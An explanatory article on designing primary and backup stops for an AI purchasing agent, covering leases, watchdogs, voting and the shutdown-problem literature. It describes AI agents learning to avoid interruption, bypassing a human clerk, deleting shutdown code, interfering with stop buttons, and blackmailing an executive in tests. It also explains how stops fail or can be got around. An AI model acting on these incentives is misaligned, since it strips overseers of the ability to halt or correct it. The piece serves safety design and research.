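Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's settlement order against the firm, traces the loss to one missed server. A technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the flag that turned on the new code on the other seven turned on this old function instead. Knight had since moved the step that counted completed trades, so the eighth server kept sending orders that the exchanges had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades.

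According to the SEC's press release, staff received 97 automatic emails about the router before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, did not show the account's limit and fell behind in heavy trading, so its figures were wrong. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed its 2 million dollar limit in about a second, but no program linked the limit to the router. Knight did have automatic cut-offs for some strategies of one trading group.

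The technology staff tried several remedies while the router kept trading. One was to remove the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on the old function there too. That repair depended on a correct diagnosis, while disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have worked whatever the cause. The SEC found that the staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The purchasing company can adopt a rule that if a stop does not work, staff use a stronger stop next and leave repairs until the agent has halted.

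### Three ways to trigger the backup

A person can trigger the backup. For example, if the clerk presses stop and sees no confirmation that the agent has halted, the clerk calls the bank. People can handle unplanned situations and judge whether a stronger stop would do more harm than the agent. But they may be absent, and Perez notes that attention fades when someone supervises a process that rarely requires intervention.

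Human operators are also slow. A NASA official told Aerospace America journalist O'Callaghan that a human operator typically takes three to five seconds to decide whether to destroy a rocket in flight, while an automatic system takes milliseconds. Sometimes people decide not to use the stop. A Chinese Long March rocket that veered off course in February 1996 carried a destruct system, but according to a retired US Air Force officer, China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The rocket crashed close to a village and killed at least six people.

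A timer can trigger the backup instead. Pressing the primary stop starts a countdown, and the backup acts at zero unless a measurement from outside the agent has confirmed the halt. Nobody has to make a second decision, so the backup acts even if the clerk presses stop and leaves the desk. However, the timer only starts if someone presses the primary stop.

The system can also stop by default. It has permission to run for a short time and halts when that time is up unless the permission is renewed. Perez points out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which a system runs until somebody orders it to stop. Stopping by default works even when a stop command cannot get through, such as when the network is down. But it is the most likely of these methods to halt a healthy agent, because a lost renewal has the same effect as a decision to stop.

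### Checking from outside that the agent has halted

The clerk and the timer both need a way to tell whether the primary has worked. They cannot rely on the agent's own report. Besides the bank's and the email provider's records, the company can use other measurements that do not depend on the agent:

- Network traffic: A firewall or the cloud operator can count the data leaving the rented server. Encryption hides the contents but not the destinations or the amounts. This count misses a copy of the agent on another server.
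- The model provider's request log: It lists every call made with the agent's key, including calls from servers the company has forgotten. It misses scripts that run without a model.
- Power draw: A processor that is running a large model uses far more electricity than an idle one, so an AI developer can check its own test servers with a meter on the supply line. The purchasing agent's program uses so little power that a meter would show no difference.

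An agent may still be running when these records show no activity. The model may take 20 seconds to reply, so an agent that has sent nothing for 10 seconds may just be waiting. The log may also be late or broken. If the model provider updates it every five minutes, it can show no new activity for that long even if the agent is working. The company can check a log by having a separate program send a harmless request that should appear in it. If the request does not appear, the company cannot treat a lack of entries as evidence that the agent has halted.

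For the same reason, the timer should escalate whenever confirmation is missing, without waiting for proof that the primary has failed. A broken log then triggers a stronger stop instead of a false all-clear.

Outside measurements can also show that a stop is needed. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The purchasing company could compare the invoices it has received with the bank's payment records.

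### Dead man's control, watchdog and lease

Train drivers have long worked with a dead man's control, which stops the train by default. The driver holds down a pedal, which keeps a circuit closed and the emergency brakes off. If the driver collapses and releases the pedal, the circuit opens and the brakes come on. A broken wire also opens the circuit, so the control is fail-safe. But an unconscious driver's weight may keep the pedal down, so many trains also require the driver to respond to a signal at intervals, and they brake if the driver doesn't respond.

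A watchdog timer is a small circuit that acts when a computer program hangs. It counts down from, say, two seconds, and the program resets the count each time it completes its loop. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and the circuit typically restarts the computer. For a stop, the circuit should instead cut the power or the connection and keep it off, because a restart could bring the agent back. A watchdog detects only programs that hang. An agent program that pays the wrong supplier twice a second is still completing its loop, so the count never reaches zero.

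With a lease, the renewal comes from outside the system. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for computers that keep local copies of shared files and must not use an outdated copy. It defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. For example, a computer may use its copy for ten seconds before it has to renew the lease with the file server. If the server needs to change the file but cannot reach that computer, it waits for the lease to run out. A company can stop an agent it cannot reach in the same way, by ending the renewals and waiting.

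For the purchasing agent, a lease could work as follows:

1. Every three seconds, a renewal service checks the stop flag and the latest outside measurements. It runs in a cloud account that the agent cannot use.
2. If everything is in order, the service signs a lease that names the agent and a time of expiry ten seconds ahead. It sends the lease to the gateway that handles the agent's requests to outside services.
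3. The gateway accepts a request only while it has a valid lease for that agent.
4. When the clerk presses stop, the service signs no more leases. The gateway refuses every request once the last one has expired.

The checks in the first step matter most. A script that renews the lease every three seconds regardless of what the agent is doing shows only that the script is running. Perez likewise argues that the effectiveness of proposed chips that need renewed permission to operate depends on who decides about renewal and on what evidence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that the conditions that justified a permission at the start of a task may stop holding while the agent works. The purchasing company's service could refuse to renew if payments outnumber invoices, or if nobody has reviewed the agent's work since the previous morning.

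### The longest delay

Suppose the service signs a lease just before the clerk presses stop. The agent's activity can then continue for up to 14 seconds:

10 s lease + 1 s clock error + 3 s longest action = 14 s

The lease runs for its full ten seconds. The gateway's clock may be a second behind the renewal service's, so the gateway may accept requests for one more second. A request it accepts at the last moment may take three seconds to complete. At two actions a second, the agent could start 22 actions in those 11 seconds. If the gateway also allows only one payment a minute, at most one of those actions would be a payment.

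This calculation works only if the lease includes its expiry time. If the lease instead lasted ten seconds from arrival, one that spent five seconds in the network would expire 15 seconds after signing. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the holder subtracts the message delay and an allowance for clock error from the time the server granted. If the gateway similarly treats each lease as ending one second early, the longest delay falls to 13 seconds.

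A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but makes accidental interruptions more frequent. With renewals every three seconds, a ten-second lease runs out only if the network loses three in a row. If it loses one renewal in 100 at random, that happens about once every five weeks. A five-second lease would run out after a single loss, or about 288 times a day. A 60-second lease would almost never run out by chance, but the agent could take up to 64 seconds to stop. Real networks tend to lose messages in bursts, so the company should measure its own losses before choosing.

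Some actions justify a fresh check every time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, not just at the start of a task. This is equivalent to a lease of zero length, which can add a lot of overhead when actions are frequent. In Gray and Cheriton's file system, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic for unshared files to a tenth of what zero-length leases needed. The purchasing agent makes few payments, so the gateway can check with the renewal service before each one and rely on the lease for everything else.

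### Enforcing the expiry

The agent program should not enforce its own lease. Suppose it checks the lease, finds it valid, and then freezes for 20 seconds because the server is overloaded. When it resumes, it sends the payment even though the lease has expired. The gateway avoids this by checking the lease when the request arrives, against a clock that the agent cannot set. The bank can provide similar protection independently of the gateway by issuing payment tokens that last only a few minutes.

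Child agents need leases too, because they can outlive the agent that launched them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends passing an interruption down to them and preventing any agent from delegating more authority than it currently has. If a child's lease can never outlast its parent's, ending the parent's renewals stops the children as well. The company does not need a complete list of the children, as long as the gateway is their only route to outside services.

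If the renewal service fails, the agent stops within 14 seconds. This is safe for the purchasing agent, but every other agent that depends on the service stops too. If developers try to avoid this by letting the gateway carry on when it cannot reach the service, an attack or overload that disables the service will leave the agents running with nothing to stop them. A one-hour grace period has the same effect as a one-hour lease.

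A second copy of the service on another server is a better remedy, but both copies must receive every stop command. If the clerk's command reaches only one, the other may keep renewing the lease. The stop page should therefore show the command as accepted only after both copies have recorded it.

The service must also store each stop permanently. Otherwise it could crash, lose the record, and then renew the lease of a stopped agent after restarting. Gray and Cheriton point out that leases granted before a crash are still valid afterwards. The simplest precaution, they say, is for a restarted server to wait as long as the longest lease it has granted. The agent's lease may likewise still be valid when the renewal service goes down, so the clerk cannot assume that the agent has halted immediately.

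When the lease runs out on an agent that controls a water supply, control should pass to a simpler program or a human crew.

### A timed plan for the purchasing agent

The company can combine the lease, the timer and the telephone in one plan. The version below is for an ordinary stop. After three payments to an unknown supplier, the clerk would instead press the single button that does everything at once.

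| Time after the press | What happens | Evidence that it has worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The stop page starts the timer, sets the stop flag and ends the lease renewals | The cloud operator's list shows that the agent program has ended |
| 14 seconds | The last lease has run out, and the gateway refuses all requests | The bank and the email provider record nothing new from the agent |
| 30 seconds | Unless both signs above are present, the timer program revokes the agent's credentials, including its key to the model, and closes its network access | A test request with each old credential fails |
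| 60 seconds | Unless outside records now confirm the halt, the timer program turns off automatic restart and shuts down the server | The cloud operator lists no running server or copy |
| 2 minutes | If there is still no confirmation, a second authorised person telephones the bank and the cloud operator | Both report that they have blocked the agent |

The page starts the timer before it sets the flag, so the backup will still act if the page crashes between the two steps. The timer program runs in a separate cloud account. Only readings from the bank, the email provider and the cloud operator can cancel the countdown, so a message from the agent's server cannot. The first interval is 30 seconds because a model can take 20 seconds to reply and an action can take another three. The lease limits what the agent can do during the wait.

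Revoking credentials comes before shutting down the server because it also disables copies running elsewhere and leaves the program's memory intact for investigators. None of the steps requires anyone to know what went wrong. Meanwhile, the clerk cancels any payments the bank is still holding.

### A backup that was too weak

A backup can receive its command on time and still fail to stop the system promptly. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship rocket went off course on its first full test flight, and its on-board safety system issued a destruct command. The command was supposed to set off charges that would tear open the tanks and destroy the rocket almost instantly. The FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, wrote to SpaceX that the vehicle broke up only "after an unexpected delay". The rocket tumbled in one piece for about 40 seconds, according to O'Callaghan, although SpaceX said all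 the detonators had fired as expected.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the rocket had needed a much longer detonation cord and had probably broken up partly because of the air lower in the atmosphere. O'Callaghan found no official public account of exactly what had gone wrong. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico without hurting anyone, but the same delay just after launch could have endangered spectators. The FAA accepted 63 corrective actions, including further analysis and testing of the safety system.

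Here the decision and the signal worked, but the mechanism was apparently too weak for a rocket of Starship's size, and there was no further stop. The purchasing company could have the same problem if its backup script revokes one credential but the agent has since launched six child agents with their own credentials. The script would run without an error, and the payments would continue. A check of the bank's records would reveal this, and the plan is then to shut down the server.

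### Stops that nobody needed

A backup also causes more spurious stops, which are stops when none was needed. One happened in May 2017, four minutes into the first test flight of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, when ground equipment lost contact with the rocket and a safety officer ended the flight. O'Callaghan reports that the company later found a programming error in the ground equipment. The officer had treated a loss of data as a sign of danger, which is sensible for a rocket, and a lease works on the same rule.

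Automatic triggers for AI agents can also halt agents doing legitimate work. In an experiment in *Optional Traps* (2026), the defenders planted fake credentials and set a gateway to cut off any agent that used one. The gateway cut off three attacking agents the first time each used a fake credential and refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. But it also cut off a legitimate agent that already had the correct key and used a fake "leaked" key it found on a debugging page. Some companies would want to stop an agent that does this, but the agent's legitimate work stopped too.

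Attackers can trigger a stop. Signed commands keep impostors from ordering one, but they do not protect a lease, because an attacker can stop the agent by blocking the renewals. Sending the renewals by two separate routes makes this harder.

How much these risks matter depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons, because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. For the purchasing company, a spurious stop delays some bills, while a stop that fails could cost 840,000 dollars, as in the earlier worst case. The company should therefore accept quite a few spurious stops to avoid one failure.

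### One of two, two of two, two of three

Engineers can adjust this balance through voting. Suppose the company has several independent channels, each with its own monitor and its own way to stop the agent. Each channel has a 0.01 chance of failing when needed and produces 0.1 spurious stop signals a year. The system's overall chance of failure and rate of spurious stops depend on how many channels must agree.

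In a one-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the agent alone. The stop fails only if both channels fail, but their spurious stops add up:

failure = 0.01² = 0.0001
spurious stops = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 a year

In a two-of-two arrangement, both channels must call for a stop, so the stop fails if either channel does. A spurious stop needs two false signals at the same time. If staff take a day to notice and clear a false signal, the figures are:

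failure = 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02
spurious stops = 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/365 ≈ 0.00005 a year

In a two-of-three arrangement, any two channels can stop the agent. The stop fails if at least two of them fail, and there are three pairs that could produce false signals together:

failure = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003
spurious stops = 3 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.00016 a year

The table converts these figures into expected yearly costs, assuming that the company needs the stop once a year and loses $840,000 if the stop fails.

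| Arrangement | Chance of failure | Spurious stops a year | Yearly cost if a spurious stop costs $2,000 | Yearly cost if a spurious stop costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.1 | $8,600 | $28,400 |
| One of two | 0.0001 | 0.2 | $480 | $40,100 |
| Two of two | 0.02 | 0.00005 | $16,700 | $16,700 |
| Two of three | 0.0003 | 0.00016 | $250 | $280 |

One-of-two is the sensible choice for the purchasing company, where a spurious stop costs perhaps 2,000 dollars in staff time and late fees. A third channel would save only about 230 dollars more a year, probably less than it costs to run. If the agent controlled a production line and each spurious stop cost 200,000 dollars, one-of-two would be worse than a single channel, and the third channel would easily pay for itself. All the multi-channel figures are optimistic, because common-cause failures can disable several channels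 together or trigger false signals in all of them.

A third channel also helps when two disagree. In July 2011, an unarmed Minuteman missile launched from California headed inland instead of out over the Pacific. An Air Force commander there at the time told O'Callaghan that two guidance readings gave different directions, and officials destroyed the missile. When two readings conflict, people can tell that one must be wrong but not which one. A third reading usually shows which. A third channel also lets staff take one out for testing while the other two keep working.

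The company should restrict voting to automatic monitors and let an authorised person stop the agent without waiting for a second vote. If it installed three monitors, one alert could slow payments to one every ten minutes, and two could halt the agent. The program that counts the votes could become a new weak point, so it should run where the agent can't access it and treat a monitor that stops reporting as a vote to stop.

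## Designing the AI so that it does not work against either stop

Specialists disagree about what makes an AI system hard to stop. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) write in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge", and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch. Perez argues that stopping an agent is itself hard when its parts belong to several companies.

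El Mhamdi and colleagues use the example of self-driving cars, where the person inside can take over at any moment, while the agents Perez describes have no single control of that kind. The purchasing agent has both difficulties.

An agent with no survival instinct can still avoid a stop because a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this argument considers one goal at a time. An agent may also have the goal of respecting what people want, which may outweigh fetching the coffee. Whether an agent resists therefore depends on its goals and how it balances them. Several researchers have tried to design goals or learning methods that leave an agent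 nothing to gain from resisting.

### A robot in the rain

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually favours the actions that have earned the most. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows how interruptions can distort this learning.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. The owner wants it to work outside. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the trip to the door, working outside now earns on average:

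0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

That is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors and leave the outside boxes where they are. It has learned to avoid being switched off without touching the off switch.

The same kind of learning can disable a button. Hiding the button from the robot does not help, as Riedl and Harrison (2017) explain in *Enter the Matrix*. A robot that happens to lock the operator out of the room receives more reward in that trial, so it can learn to lock the door without ever detecting a button. Giving the robot a compensating reward for each interruption is not simple either, because the designer would have to calculate the exact amount and attach it to the right situations.

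Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as something imposed on the agent's actions, not as an event in its surroundings. During an interruption, the agent follows a substitute rule, such as "stand still". An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it still learns the behaviour that would earn the most reward if nobody interrupted it again, so the warehouse robot would keep going outside.

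Whether an agent meets this definition can depend on one detail of its learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After every step, they adjust the estimate for the action just taken:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next action − old estimate)

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Q-learning, the "next action" is the best one in the table, even if the agent does something else, while in Sarsa it is the action the agent actually takes.

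Suppose the robot steps outside and the operator immediately carries it back in. Q-learning still values the step at 1, the value of the box the robot could have carried. Sarsa values the step by what happened, so over many trips its estimate falls towards 0.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa can be corrected by using an action drawn from the agent's own rules in the update, instead of the one the interruption forced.

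They proved a similar result for an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent learner must come to resist interruption.

### What the proof leaves out

The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruption would prevent. The agent therefore has to ignore some presses while it is learning. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent obeys a press with probability 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of times it has been in that situation and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is 1, the agent obeys 90 per cent of presses at the hundredth visit and 99 per cent at the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes ignored presses rarer, but Riedl and Harrison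 point out that developers have to find a suitable schedule by experiment. An emergency stop has to work every time, so people training such an agent would still need a separate one.

Several other conditions exclude the purchasing agent:

- **Reversible actions:** The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other. A company that has paid a fraudster may never get back to where it was.
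- **The learning method:** Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers commonly train language models with methods from this family.
- **No advance notice:** They leave open what happens when the agent knows that an interruption is coming, and suggest that this may need a completely different solution. An agent that reads on Monday that the company will shut it down on Thursday is in exactly this position.
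- **A fixed program:** Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that the agents in the proofs cannot modify their own code. An agent that can edit files on its own server may be able to.

Agents that are safely interruptible individually may not be safely interruptible together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two learning cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never brakes when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow closely, because the extra reward for keeping the traffic moving outweighs a small penalty for driving too near. Adam is then afraid to brake even on snow, although his brake pedal still works.

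The proposed remedy is to let the agents detect interruptions and exclude the affected steps from their learning. The purchasing company could face a milder version of the problem if a second agent managed its stock. That agent might learn to let supplies run very low, because the clerk hesitates to stop the purchasing agent when urgent orders are waiting.

### The off-switch game

A safely interruptible agent has no learned reason to avoid a stop. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for conditions under which an agent would have a positive reason to allow one. In their game, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is.

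Suppose the purchasing agent is considering an unusual bulk order. It estimates a 0.8 chance that the order is worth 10 points to the company and a 0.2 chance that it will cost the company 20 points. It has three options:

- It can bypass the clerk and place the order, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the order and wait. A clerk who always judges correctly lets a good order through and switches the agent off before a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points.

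Waiting is best even though the agent already believes the order is probably good, because if the clerk stops it, that is evidence that the order was bad.

Real clerks make mistakes. If the clerk errs with probability *e*, equally often with good and bad orders, waiting is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

This equals 4 when *e* is one third. If the clerk is wrong more often than that, the agent does better by bypassing the clerk. The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident:

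| Agent's estimate that the order is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which waiting no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model of human error, in which people err more often when little is at stake, so their exact limits differ. But they also find that an agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to wait for a person only if that person is perfectly rational. As an example, they say that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

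*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes how a designer has to balance a robot's uncertainty about what people want. A robot that is too sure has little reason to let an irrational person switch it off, but one that is too unsure asks so often that it is of little use.

The argument also assumes an agent that really aims at the company's good and knows how unsure it should be, which is probably the hardest part to achieve. An agent that is confident but mistaken about what the company wants would make the same calculation and bypass the clerk. Conitzer adds that such approaches can also fail because of people, who may be unable to tell when they should shut an AI down or may put it off because the AI is profitable.

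### Making the agent indifferent

In 2015, Nate Soares and three co-authors described a broader aim, which they called corrigibility. Thorstad lists their four criteria. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

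One approach to the first criterion gives the agent two goals and a button that switches between them. The agent tries to score well at its work until somebody presses the button, and then at shutting down in an orderly way. If the purchasing agent expects 100 points for a month of ordering and 10 for a good shutdown, a press would lower its expected score by 90 points, so it has a reason to prevent one. If the shutdown were worth more than the work, the agent would have a reason to cause a press, and Arbital warns that it might get its programmers to press the button.

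Armstrong proposed cancelling the difference with a bonus, θ, that the agent receives only after a press:

θ = best achievable work score − best achievable shutdown score

In the example, θ is 90 points, so the agent expects 100 points with or without a press and has no reason to influence whether someone presses the button. This approach is called utility indifference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of Soares's co-authors, found a flaw in it. Suppose the agent can free some disk space by deleting the code that saves open orders during a shutdown. Deleting the code lowers the best achievable shutdown score from 10 to 2 but raises θ from 90 to 98, so the agent still expects 100 points after a press. It therefore behaves as if only the work mattered, and has a reason to delete the code if the extra disk space helps its work even slightly. Designers could prevent the bonus from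 adjusting in this way, but the agent would then disagree with later versions of itself that use a different θ.

Another attempt makes the agent plan as if the chance of a press were fixed, for example at 25 per cent, so that it has no reason to try to change it. Arbital describes a strange result in which the agent could buy a lottery ticket and commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses. Because the agent treats the chance of a press as 25 per cent, it calculates that the ticket has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Arbital lists several other attempts and describes the problem as still open.

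### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked how general the difficulty is. In his version, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither prevents nor causes a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thorstad explains the first of his three theorems. An agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Suppose it expects 100 points if nobody presses the button and 10 if somebody does:

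| Action | Chance of a press | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 55 |
| Try to prevent a press | 10% | 91 |
| Try to cause a press | 90% | 19 |

The agent will try to prevent a press. If the scores were reversed, it would try to cause one. According to the theorem, any agent that satisfies six conditions and prefers one of the two futures will reliably interfere with the button. "Prefers" here describes what the agent would choose, not what it feels.

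Most of the conditions are familiar requirements of consistent choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Under the most debatable one, the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad points out that some natural responses involve rejecting this condition. For instance, a designer might try to build a purchasing agent that would rather miss Friday's orders than edit the script behind the stop button.

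According to Perez, the three theorems show a trade-off. An agent is more useful if it distinguishes finely between outcomes or gives weight to distant results, but it can also have a stronger incentive to interfere, even when it must give something up to do so. Both qualities are desirable in an agent that compares suppliers and negotiates yearly contracts.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes removing the preference on which the first theorem depends. The agent would have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If two plans both end with a shutdown on Thursday, it chooses the one that fills more orders. It has no preference between a plan that ends on Thursday and one that ends on Friday, and chooses between them at random.

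Having no preference between shutdown on Thursday and shutdown on Friday differs from being indifferent between them. An exactly indifferent agent will choose Friday if Friday offers one extra dollar of savings, but an agent with no preference will still have none after the extra dollar, so small advantages do not give it a reason to delay the shutdown.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning a large loss in performance. Whether that loss is justified depends on how likely the model is to resist shutdown and how much harm resistance could do. For an agent that can lose at most a few thousand dollars before the bank stops it, even a modest loss in performance may be too much.

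### Ranking the stop above everything else

A designer might instead give the agent a large penalty for disobeying a stop. If the penalty is 1,000 points, a task worth 2,000 will outweigh it. Even with a penalty of a million points, the agent would accept a one-in-a-million chance of disobeying to complete a task worth two points. Alessio Benavoli and two colleagues prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that no ordinary scale of points can make disobedience always the worse choice, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward.

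One solution is to rank the stop command above all the agent's other goals, much as a dictionary ranks the first letter of a word above the rest. "Azure" comes before "baker" because a comes before b, even though the second letter of "azure" is z and the second letter of "baker" is a. Likewise, the agent first compares plans by whether they obey the stop command, and considers savings and deadlines only if the plans are equal in that respect.

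Because the rules are ranked, the wording of the top rule is extremely important. If it required the agent to make disobedience as unlikely as possible, even a tiny reduction in that chance would outrank all of the company's orders, and the agent might do nothing but guard its stop button. Perez also notes that the solution from Benavoli and colleagues requires the systems around the agent to be able to bring it to a safe state. This matters because an agent that obeys a stop command instantly can still leave a payment unrecorded.

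### An AI that aims to be switched off

Conitzer proposes giving a very capable AI the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, the outer one is as strong as possible, and pressing a simple button between them shuts the AI down.

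While the AI cannot leave the inner sandbox, its best option is to do the work. If it can leave, it presses the button and halts. Designers should therefore let the AI leave the inner sandbox if it has any ability that would worry them. If they are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a public web page that opens the sandbox when the AI visits it. If they are worried about manipulation, they can let the AI open the sandbox by solving puzzles that require an understanding of people but are easier than manipulating them.

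Conitzer spends much of the paper on what could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first launch other AIs to make sure it stays off. If it follows certain theories of rational choice, it might help similar AIs shut down before shutting itself down. Or people might come to depend on an AI that works well for years, then reaches the button and shuts itself down.

His informal proof that nobody would create a dangerous AI under this scheme assumes that designers anticipate every dangerous ability, that AI does not improve in jumps large enough to skip the warning stage, that the AI presses the button as soon as it can, and that people then stop building stronger AIs. The safety valve achieves nothing if developers respond to a shutdown by just strengthening the inner sandbox.

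### What a second stop changes

These proposals are mostly about an agent with one stop. Conclusions about an agent with a primary and a backup are inferences from the proposals, not results proved in them.

Making an agent indifferent to one stop button does not make it indifferent to another. Suppose the designer applies the bonus θ to the purchasing company's stop page, so that pressing "stop" there leaves the agent's expected score at 100. If the bank blocks the account instead, the agent receives no bonus and can finish only, say, 30 points' worth of work. The agent has no reason to interfere with the stop page, but it would gain 70 points by preventing the block. It might also press the primary stop itself when it expects the block, because that would secure the full 100 points.

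Safe interruptibility has a similar gap. Orseau and Armstrong's proof relies on the interruption acting on the agent's own choice of action, so that the learning method can leave it out, but a good backup acts outside the agent. If the bank refuses a payment, the agent has still chosen its action and got a poor result, as if a supplier had run out of stock. Even Q-learning will learn from that refusal, and may learn to get around it by paying by card. A developer who trains the agent on records of its past work should therefore mark every refusal that came from a stop. Deleting those records may not be enough, because Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes can distort what an agent learns.

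The designer can close part of this gap by defining "stop" as a result instead of a particular button. For example, *Human Control* (Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, 2023) defines shutdown as the system and any subagents being off, and treats the agent's decision to obey separately. For the purchasing agent, the definition could cover every authorised halt, whether it comes from the stop page, an expired lease, the cloud operator or the bank. It should also cover any child agents.

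A broad definition is hard to apply because an agent often cannot tell a stop from an outage. The agent should try again later if the bank's website is down for five minutes, but not if the bank has blocked the account. The gateway can return a different message in each case, but the agent has to believe the message, and a dishonest supplier might try to imitate it.

The off-switch game's reason for accepting a stop does not extend well to automatic backups. In that game, the agent accepts a stop because the person's decision is evidence about whether its plan is good. A lease that expires because the network lost three renewals provides no such evidence. Suppose lost renewals halt the agent in 10 per cent of cases, whether or not its plan is good. The bulk order is then worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 points instead of 4, so the agent would gain by bypassing the lease. Spurious stops weaken the agent's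 reason to cooperate, which is another argument for keeping them rare.

An agent with Conitzer's goal would instead have an incentive to get itself halted. If the company's monitor halts any agent that pays an unknown supplier, the agent could easily get halted by paying one. The proposal therefore suits a separate button inside a sandbox better than stops that respond to harm.

Finally, an indifferent agent has no reason to keep either stop working. If it notices that the stop page still points to the old server, it loses nothing by not reporting the problem. If deleting the timer program would free some disk space, it may delete it. Both stops could fail over several months, even though the agent is not trying to escape.

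The third criterion in "Corrigibility" (Soares et al.) is that the agent should repair the stops. But an agent that can repair a stop can also change it, and the backup is independent of the primary only if access to one gives no access to the other. A sensible compromise is to let the agent report faults to a person and give it no means of fixing them. The company should not take a lack of reports as proof that the stops work.

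### How often models resist

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found in controlled tests that some leading models frequently interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown.

One objection is that the instructions were ambiguous. Thorstad reports that when the interpretability team at Google DeepMind repeated the test on three leading models with clearer instructions on how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. These results suggest that many models resisted because they were given two conflicting instructions and prioritized the task.

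Thorstad adds that most of the resistance that continued despite firm instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and that none of the tasks involved serious harm. He therefore considers the study weak evidence about catastrophes. It is stronger evidence about ordinary use, because instructions there are often ambiguous. The purchasing agent might have one instruction to complete all orders by Friday and another, written months earlier by somebody else, to stop when asked.

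Agents misbehave less often in tests with everyday situations. *The Shadow Self* (2026) examined 21 agents in realistic scenarios with no attacker, malfunction or harmful request. Perez reports a misbehaviour rate of 15.8 per cent in scenarios about resisting shutdown, among the lowest of the motives tested, compared with 26.0 per cent for avoiding effort. By contrast, in Anthropic's simulated company, where models faced replacement and knew a compromising secret, leading models blackmailed an executive in 79 to 96 per cent of runs.

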